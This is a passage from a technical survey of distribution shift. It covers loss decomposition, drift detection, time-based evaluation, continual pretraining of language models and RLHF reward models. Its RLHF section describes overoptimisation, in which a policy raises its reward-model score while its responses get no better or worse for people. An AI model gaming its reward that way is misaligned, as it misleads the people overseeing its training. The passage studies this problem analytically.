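Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the causes by comparing losses on inputs that occur in both the old and the new data. Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss at input x under each. S is a shared distribution, which gives weight only to inputs that occur in both. The rise in the model's loss is the sum of three terms:

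E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], for the move from old inputs to shared inputs

E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], for the changed relation

E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], for the move from shared inputs to new inputs

The middle term uses the same mix of inputs on both sides, so it is nonzero only if the relation has changed. The other two terms keep the relation fixed and change the mix.

Suppose a shop predicts which customers will return, and its customers grow older:

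| Age | Share of old data | Share of new data | Share of S | Error in old data | Error in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% | none |
| 30–44 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 45–59 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 40% |

The overall error rises from 8.5% to 33.5%. On the shared customers, the error is 15% under the old relation and 22.5% under the new one. Of the 25-point rise, 6.5 points come from the first term, 7.5 from the changed relation and 11 from the last term.

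Cai and colleagues make S proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the old and new densities. This favours inputs that are common in both datasets. To estimate S, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as a learner would for importance weighting. With equal amounts of old and new data, each old example gets weight g(x), the estimated probability that x is new, and each new example gets 1 − g(x). These weights never exceed 1, whereas ordinary importance weights have no upper limit. If the datasets overlap little, only a few examples get much weight, so the estimate is noisy.

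One of their examples is a model that predicts employment from census data. It is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and for 61% in Maryland. A large first term would call for reweighting the West Virginia data, a large middle term for new labels from Maryland or more input variables, and a large last term for a survey of the groups that are rare in West Virginia. The method needs enough labelled data from Maryland to evaluate a model, but it doesn't need enough to train one.

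### What the division cannot attribute

The shop has no old error rate for customers aged 60 and over. The model may have extrapolated badly from a relation that never changed, or older customers may have behaved differently a year earlier. No analysis of these data can determine which happened. The method counts the loss as an effect of changed inputs, but only by convention. If the date is one of the inputs, the old and new data have no inputs in common, and the middle term is undefined.

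Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two input terms is also somewhat arbitrary, because S could be defined in other ways. They found that the choice of definition made little difference to their qualitative conclusions.

The middle term measures the effect of a concept shift on one model, which can be very different from the size of the shift. In the two-feature example, V matches the label 75% of the time before and after the shift, while the probability p that S matches it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. This changes the label probabilities at all four inputs. The error of a model that follows S rises by 80 percentage points, and the method attributes 71 of them to the changed relation. For a model that follows V, the middle term is zero, because the model's error rises where the features agree and falls by the same amount where they disagree. A small middle term therefore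 suggests that the concept shift has little overall effect on the error of the model in use, but another model trained on the same data might still fail.

### Which shift is more common?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using more than 86,000 model configurations, and found that concept shift was the most common kind. They argue that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, so findings from those benchmarks about which methods work may not hold when P(Y | X) changes.

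Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended this analysis from 169 pairs of domains to 7,650. They used three datasets from a US census survey, whose labels were income, a recent change of address and public health insurance. For each dataset, they trained on one of 51 state-level regions and tested on another, which gives 2,550 pairs. They applied the three-term division with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and concluded that the losses came mainly from changes in the relation between the features and the label.

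This evidence is weaker than the number of pairs implies, because the pairs reuse the same 51 regions. The chart behind the conclusion also shows only the 500 pairs per dataset with the largest loss from concept shift, a selection that favours the conclusion. None of the pairs compares two periods, so the results provide little evidence about drift over time.

A second result fits the conclusion better. Zeng and colleagues wrote each table row as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then fine-tuned the network on 32 labelled examples from the target region. On the insurance task, this raised the F1 score by an average of 1.2 points across all pairs, but by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the largest concept shift. A larger gain on those pairs is expected, because new labels should help most where the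 old ones are misleading.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a different pattern in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on TableShift's 15 tasks, which all have yes/no labels. The loss of accuracy in the new domain correlated with the change in label frequencies (coefficient about 0.7) but had no clear relation to their measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

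The correlation probably depends heavily on four tasks that have the largest changes in label frequencies and the largest losses. With a tuned baseline, these four lose 11 to 34 points, while the other 11 tasks lose 1 to 6. The correlation is also not evidence for either kind of shift, since both can change the label frequencies.

In an exploratory analysis, Gardner and colleagues report that changes in the models' predictions closely followed changes in the inputs (a correlation of 0.99). They suggest that covariate shift may explain most of the loss that label frequencies and ordinary accuracy leave unexplained. This is weak evidence, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so the same correlation could appear even if concept shift had caused the whole loss.

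The choice of domains may explain some of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues compared places, where differences in laws and economic conditions can change the relation between inputs and outcome. Many TableShift tasks instead divide people by a trait such as disability or body mass index, which can greatly change the mix of inputs. Gardner and colleagues also kept only tasks with a statistically significant loss of accuracy, so TableShift cannot show how often shifts reduce accuracy in general.

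Zeng and colleagues state that covariate shift is the usual case for images because people label different kinds of image consistently, though they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it themselves. The claim is plausible because a person labeling a photograph usually sees only the photograph, so the input contains almost everything that determined the label, whereas a row in a table often omits much of what determined the outcome. But this argument applies to the whole image, and a neural network may discard part of it. The relation between the remaining features and the label can then still change.

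### How an unrecorded variable produces concept shift

Suppose the label depends on an input X and on a variable U that nobody recorded. The relation that a model can learn is an average over U:

P(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X)

If the distribution of U given X drifts, P(Y | X) usually drifts too, even though P(Y | X, U) stays fixed.

For example, let X be a loan applicant's income and let U be whether the applicant has heavy debts elsewhere. Among low-income applicants, 70% of those with heavy debts default, compared with 10% of the rest. These rates never change, but the share of low-income applicants with heavy debts rises from 20% to 80%, by one percentage point a month. The default rate among low-income applicants therefore rises from 22% to 58%, and from the 47th month the best prediction for a low-income applicant is default.

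If borrowers' debts changed gradually, a lender that recorded only income would see a concept shift, while one that also recorded debts would see a covariate shift, and all its old data would remain valid. The distribution of incomes could stay the same throughout, so the lender recording only income might see no sign of the change in its inputs.

A stand-in for the missing variable can remove much of the problem. Suppose the lender does not know about the debts but has a credit warning that is present for 90% of applicants with heavy debts and 10% of the others. The default rates for low-income applicants are then as follows:

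| Information | Default rate at the start | Default rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 22% | 58% |
| Income, warning present | 52% | 68% |
| Income, no warning | 12% | 28% |

The relation still drifts, but by 17 points instead of 36, and the best prediction no longer changes.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which a hidden variable U affects both the inputs X and the label Y. In the paper's simulation, Y increases with X within every domain, but the domains differ in average U, and Y decreases with X in the pooled data. A linear model trained on X alone learned the wrong direction, as did IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean, recovered the right direction. Adding a stand-in for U improved the predictions further.

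Reddy and colleagues also present a theorem that extra inputs carrying information about the label reduce concept shift. The theorem applies only to inputs that are neither causes nor effects of the label. In ColoredMNIST, colour depends on the label, so the theorem does not cover it, and adding colour to shape creates a concept shift where there was none.

Their evidence from real data is less convincing. They measured the shifts in eight TableShift tasks with mutual information and found every kind of shift in all eight. But for seven of the tasks, the reported concept shift is larger than one bit, the most information a yes/no label can carry, so we cannot tell from the figures which shift is larger. Finding several kinds of shift together also does not establish that a hidden variable caused them, since a new law could change the relation between inputs and label while the population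 changes for other reasons.

XGBoost averaged 77.0% accuracy in new domains, compared with 72.3% for GroupDRO, 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for V-REx. Reddy and colleagues take this as support for learning a separate relation in each domain. But XGBoost was trained on pooled data, and the figures are averages over randomly chosen settings, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage.

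### Detecting drift on a stream

Measuring how much each cause contributed to a loss requires two datasets to compare. On a stream, a drift detector estimates whether and when the distribution changed, usually by comparing an older window of examples with a recent one. Many detectors compare the model's error rates in the two windows, which requires labels to arrive promptly. Others compare only the inputs.

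Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, describe a detector of the second kind:

1. Divide the training data, a reference window and a recent window into equal numbers of small batches.
2. Measure the distance between each training batch and a reference batch, and between the same training batch and a recent batch.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of distances have different averages.
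4. Report drift if they differ by more than chance would explain.

Tan and colleagues note that such a method can detect a change in the inputs, alone or together with a change in the relation, but cannot detect a change in the relation alone. When P(X) stays fixed, both windows contain inputs drawn from the same distribution, so any alarm is due to chance, however much the labels have changed. In the lending example, a change in the relation alone could go undetected for years, because the lender learns whether a loan was good only after the borrower has repaid it or defaulted.

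*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which it introduced known changes. One detector that used only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the features suddenly changed places. Its average rank was 13.1 when one class suddenly took another's label, which leaves the inputs unchanged. It did equally badly when one class became rarer, but that kind of change normally affects the inputs too, so this failure must have another cause, such as a signal too weak for the method.

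Monitoring errors can also miss a shift. In the two-feature example, a model that follows V is still wrong 25% of the time as S goes from a good predictor to a misleading one.

Slow drift gives a weak signal in either case. If an error rate rises by δ per example, two adjacent windows of m examples differ by mδ on average. The noise in that difference shrinks as 1/√m, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as δ · m^(3/2). A drift eight times slower therefore needs windows four times as long for an equally clear signal.

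In the benchmark, most detectors also scored lower on gradual changes than on abrupt ones, even though an alarm at any point in the transition counted as correct. During the gradual changes, the data alternated between two concepts.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the data cannot settle the question that detectors of this kind try to answer. When the distribution keeps moving, a window shows only an average of the distributions it covers. In their example, the mean of a variable climbs from 0 to 10. If a detector cuts the stream in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about half as much as the end points do. A cut near one end gives one window that represents that end well and another that represents the opposite end badly. The result therefore depends on where the detector cuts the stream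 as well as on the data.

They also object that nobody can normally check an alarm, because real streams do not come with a record of when drift occurred. An alarm usually triggers retraining on recent data, which can improve accuracy even if the alarm was false. Better accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a detector works, although researchers often treat it as a sign that it does.

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared many methods on 11 streams to test whether drift detectors are worth having. The table shows the accuracy of four random forests on five of those streams. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and the adaptive forest uses drift detectors to replace failing trees. The last three forests in the table updated at the same intervals.

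| Stream | Never retrained | Adaptive, with detectors | Retrained on recent data | Retrained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, abrupt drift | 55.8% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| Insects, incremental drift | 19.3% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Electricity | 62.6% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 78.2% |
| Weather | 72.8% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 79.1% |
| Forest cover | 67.3% | 69.7% | 78.1% | 78.7% |

Retraining on all data beat the adaptive forest on eight of the 11 streams, and retraining on recent data beat it on seven. When the adaptive forest could learn from every label immediately, it beat the forest retrained on all data for six of the 11 streams.

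These results show that scheduled retraining is a strong alternative to detection, but they don't isolate the effect of the detectors, because the forests also differ in how they learn. Detection does better in comparisons that keep the classifier fixed. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier, the median rank among all methods (lower is better) was 17 without resets, 12 with scheduled resets and 9 with the best detector. For a single decision tree that learns from a stream, the corresponding ranks were 13, 13 and 9. The best detector was chosen after seeing the results, so its lead may be partly luck.

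The benchmark framework overcomes the objection about checking alarms, at least in controlled experiments. It shuffles each real dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduces one change at a known point, repeating this 50 times for each type of change. The change point is known, so the framework can count missed changes and false alarms directly instead of relying on accuracy after retraining. SEED and STEPD, two detectors that monitor errors, were the most consistent.

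This is a weaker answer to the objection about windows, because each test stream has a stable period before and after the change, so there is always a good place to cut it. A stream that drifts continuously may have no such place. Shuffling also removes the seasonal patterns and the similarity between neighbouring examples that make real streams difficult, and the tests assume that labels arrive immediately.

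But "ill-posed" is too strong for detection as a whole. Whether two given windows have the same average error is a well-defined question, and a test can answer it with a known rate of false alarms. The test does not give the moment of change, and under continuous drift no such moment exists. If the drift is steady, a detector can also work without splitting the stream, by fitting a straight line to the individual errors as in the earlier example. Gower-Winter and colleagues still want detection to show where and how a stream is changing, which would be more useful under continuous drift than a yes or no.

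### Splitting the data by time

Drift can also escape notice before a model is used. The usual way to estimate accuracy is to set aside a random part of the data for testing. If the data cover several years, the training and test sets contain the same mixture of years, so the test measures how well the model predicts other cases from the years it was trained on. Duan and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeats such a split several times, also assumes that the data are stable.

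With the steady fall of p from 0.9 to 0.7, the difference affects which model looks best:

| Test data | Error from following S | Error from following V |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter of the 8,000 examples | 20% | 25% |
| Last 2,000 examples | 27.5% | 25% |
| Next 2,000 examples, if the trend continues | 32.5% | 25% |

A random split favours S, while a split by time correctly favours V. But the split by time underestimates the future error from following S, because the drift continues after the last test example.

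On the hospital mortality task in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, a model trained on a mixture of all years scored 18 points higher in the later years than one trained on the early years alone. A random split would have hidden this gap because its training set includes data from all years.

A split by time shows the total loss but not its cause. Duan and colleagues looked for both kinds of shift in data from the online retailer that launched a large promotion after its training period. A two-dimensional map of the customers showed little overlap between the periods, which indicates covariate shift. They also trained a separate model on each period and found that the role of large email discounts had reversed, which they interpret as concept shift.

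The lack of overlap makes that interpretation less certain. The two models were trained on different kinds of customers, so the reversal might reflect who received the discounts rather than a change in how a given customer responds to them. Comparing similar customers from both periods would be a better test, but with 368 features and so little overlap, there may be too few similar customers to compare.

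## Where do the two shifts appear in the training of language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which is the label Y, from the preceding text, which is the input X. Covariate shift occurs when new topics and writing styles change P(X), and concept shift occurs when the way the same text continues changes. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the governor of the Bank of England?" changes whenever a new governor takes office.

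The data distribution can keep shifting during training because the text comes from different years. It also shifts when a model trains on its own outputs, since every update changes what the model writes.

### Text from different years

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small language model on each year of three collections of web text that begin in 2013. They tested each model on every year and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the test year itself, which removes the effect of some years being harder to predict. The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years, and was larger when the test year came after the training year than when it came before.

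Thomas and colleagues did not measure how much of this loss comes from each kind of shift. Part of the drift comes from how the text was collected. In 2017, Common Crawl, the free web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites in each collection at least doubled. A new mix of sites can cause covariate shift. Because the preceding text often does not reveal which site it comes from, P(Y | X) also changes if the sites tend to continue the same words differently, as it did for the lender that recorded income but not debts.

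Concept shift is easier to identify in single facts. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the correct answer to a question as a function of time that stays constant and then jumps. Many such jumps can add up to gradual drift. If 10,000 facts each change once in ten years, at random dates, about 83 change in a given month. The paper also distinguishes stale recall, in which a model gives an answer that was correct during its training, from confabulation, in which the answer was never correct. Of these two errors, concept shift would produce only stale recall.

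Adding a year to the question makes the answer permanent, just as adding the time to the inputs removed the concept shift in the two-feature example. An update should therefore change the answer to the undated question and preserve the answers for past years. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) tested this by further training a language model on 5,324 real facts whose answers changed between 2001 and 2023, such as a team's head coach. The training included replay, which mixes in older material to prevent forgetting. For facts that the replay left out, the model forgot about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right, even though those answers were still correct.

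### Updating a model month by month

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for updating a language model as new web text arrives. It uses 114 monthly Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. In the main runs, a 3-billion-parameter model first trains on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on about 2.9 billion tokens for each later month, without access to future months.

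Li and colleagues compared two forms of replay. "Half replay" always takes half the tokens from the current month and spreads the rest evenly over earlier ones. "Equal replay" gives every month so far the same share, so the current month supplies less than 1% of the tokens by the end. They also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The basic schedule returns to the same peak rate each month, while a declining schedule lowers the peak over time.

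The alternative is to retrain from scratch on all the text available so far. Li and colleagues did this seven times, roughly every two years. These runs used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as a full run of monthly updates. The table compares the methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each figure is the difference in log-perplexity from a model retrained on all months, so 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher than that model's.

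| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, declining learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal replay | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half replay, declining learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, the model predicts the current month best but forgets earlier ones. A declining learning rate reduces the forgetting somewhat, and replay reduces it much more. On earlier months, half replay with a declining rate almost matches retraining. It does better than retraining on current and later months, partly because a retrained model can be up to two years out of date. No method does well on later months, and the choice of method changes the loss on them by less than 0.02.

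Updating saves computation because it reuses one model. The final updated model had trained on 440 billion tokens, compared with 220 billion for the last retrained one. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens, it did worse than the retrained series in all three columns.

### Subjects that change fast and slowly

The effect of replay also depends on the subject. The next table gives results for text from the current month, using answers from two question-and-answer sites and the documentation of two programming libraries.

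| Subject | No replay | Half replay | Equal replay | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow (programming) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Replay improved performance on mathematics and the older NumPy library, which change slowly, but hurt it on StackOverflow and PyTorch, which change faster, so no single amount of replay is best for a model that has to cover all four. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a more selective method that schedules each example's next review and limits the share of old examples in each batch.

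Harm from replay is not necessarily a sign of concept shift, because old text can be unhelpful without being wrong. PyTorch came out in 2016, so web pages from 2013 don't mention it and only take up part of the training budget. By contrast, an old StackOverflow answer may be wrong because it recommends a command that no longer works. Li and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

Li and colleagues came closest to isolating concept shift with Wikipedia, where they tested changed and unchanged passages separately, looking only at proper nouns. Without replay, the loss on later months was 0.072 for changed passages and 0.056 for unchanged ones. But a changed passage may introduce a new subject as well as give a new answer to an old question, so the difference does not measure concept shift alone. Perplexity also does not show how many answers are out of date. They looked for tests based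 on accuracy but found the results too noisy for models of this size.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found that a model can be updated with little overall forgetting even without deliberate replay. They continued training six open models on web text from after each model's cutoff date, the end of its original training data. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in this text were new to the archive. The rest were revisits to known pages, so training on the new text also replayed much of the old. On questions drawn from daily news, the average F1 rose by 0.043 for the period after the cutoff and 0.027 for the period before it.

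The monthly releases in *TiC-LM* also contain revisited pages, yet models forgot a lot without extra replay. The number of updates may explain the difference. Li and colleagues made 113, covering 11 years of text, while Öncel and colleagues made one, from at most 16 months of text. The tests also differ, as general web text includes many details of style and format that news questions don't test.

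The averages hide many changes in individual answers. On true/false questions about events after the cutoff, the model with the largest gain, OLMo2-7B, corrected 25.3% of its answers but got wrong another 13.1% that it had previously got right. Across all their runs, Öncel and colleagues found that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained.

Some of the gains may not come from new knowledge. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on true/false questions rose by 16.7 points for events before the cutoff and by 12.2 points for later ones, which suggests that it partly got better at this type of question. On multiple-choice questions, five of the six models improved more on the later events, as expected if they had learned new facts. The two periods have different questions, so the comparison does not test whether a model replaced an old answer with a new one.

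### A reward model for a moving policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses written by a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. The language model, now called the policy, is then trained to write responses that get high scores.

For the reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the rater's choice. Its training pairs usually come from an early version of the policy. As the policy changes, its responses change too, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The policy's scores may keep rising while people find its responses no better or even worse, a problem called overoptimisation.

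Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret this as covariate shift combined with a reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere, as in the earlier example with a single threshold. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with importance weights. If raters preferred response a to response b, the weight of that comparison is

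w = [π_new(a) · π_new(b) · P_new(a preferred)] / [π_old(a) · π_old(b) · P_old(a preferred)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gives response a to the prompt. If people's judgements of a given pair stay fixed, the preference terms cancel. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so the remaining terms are known exactly and the weights don't need to be estimated.

If the judgements change, the preference terms do not cancel. For example, if a company tells its raters to start preferring shorter answers, the same pair of responses may get the opposite label. This is concept shift, and the probabilities of the responses contain no information about it.

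In a small artificial task, Ackermann and colleagues measured how often the reward model ranked pairs of outputs correctly. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, and retraining it with weights improved its accuracy near the current policy. On language tasks, they measured the quality of the responses instead of the reward model's accuracy. For a small summarization model, the share of summaries judged better than a reference rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with three rounds of their method.

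It is unclear how much of this gain came from correcting the shift. In the language tasks, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a comparison that has become a million times more probable gets less than 2% more weight than one whose probability is unchanged. A penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, and their method also updates that version after each round. In a separate test with one run per method, making only this change to the penalty raised the result from 59.6% to 67.5%. Two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%, and three reached 71.7%.

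*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) treats earlier outputs and the current policy's outputs as two domains. It adapts the reward model to the current outputs throughout training and reports that the policy learned faster and generalised better.

### Refreshing the reward model with new comparisons

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest comparisons.

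This result is expected under covariate shift, because the old labels are still correct. But the pooled data were also up to four times as large, which would help in any case. If the raters' standards had changed between rounds, some of the old labels would have been wrong, and pooling might have done harm.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched standard training on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. This tenfold reduction can't be attributed to the frequent updates alone, because the method also selects pairs of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. Frequent updates also made training unstable in earlier versions of this approach, which improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues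 prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal.

Both studies used a larger reward model with fixed preferences in place of human raters. The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues also used simulated raters. Human judgements therefore could not drift in any of the three studies, so the results provide no evidence about concept shift.

### When the learner causes the drift

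*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, and assumes that using the same model again would produce the same distribution.

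All the drift then comes from changes to the model, and it stops if retraining no longer changes the model. Drift in the outside world continues whatever the learner does, so the error of a learner tracking a steadily changing concept levels off above zero.

In one of their examples, a model predicts a biased coin. X is −1 or 1, the model's predicted probability of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

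P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The last term is the model's influence on the labels. P(X) is fixed, so changing θ causes pure concept shift. Each retraining fits the current P(Y|X) and gives θ_new = μ + εθ_old. Starting from θ = 0 with μ = ε = 0.2, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. A model with θ = 0.25 is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would return the same model.

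The stable model is not the best one, however. The squared error of a model on the coin it produces is

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is 0.1875 at θ = 0.25 but only 0.1833 at θ = 1/3. The better model exaggerates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this model because each round treats the current coin as fixed.

Retraining is proven to converge if the loss function is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and otherwise well behaved, and the distribution is not too sensitive to the model. Without these conditions, it may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than 1/2 and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses, so the proof does not guarantee that RLHF converges.

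*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) considers cases where the model affects only the label, and only through its prediction. Adding the deployed model's prediction as an input then keeps the relation between the inputs and the label fixed, as adding the date did for drift over time. But if only one model has been in use and its prediction depends entirely on X, the effect of the prediction can't be distinguished from that of X in the data.

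When human judgements stay fixed during RLHF, training the policy still changes the reward model's inputs. Developers can slow this drift with a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version. But the drift is likely to favour responses that the reward model overrates, because the policy is trained to raise its score. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average are then on average only 1 point better in true quality, and the other point is error. A reward model can therefore be less accurate on the responses the policy learns to write than on ordinary responses.

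Language models can also change the web text that later models train on. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-generated text on two of their collections. The estimated share of AI-generated text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Most of the other trends they measured began years earlier, so AI-generated text cannot explain them, though it may have sped them up recently.
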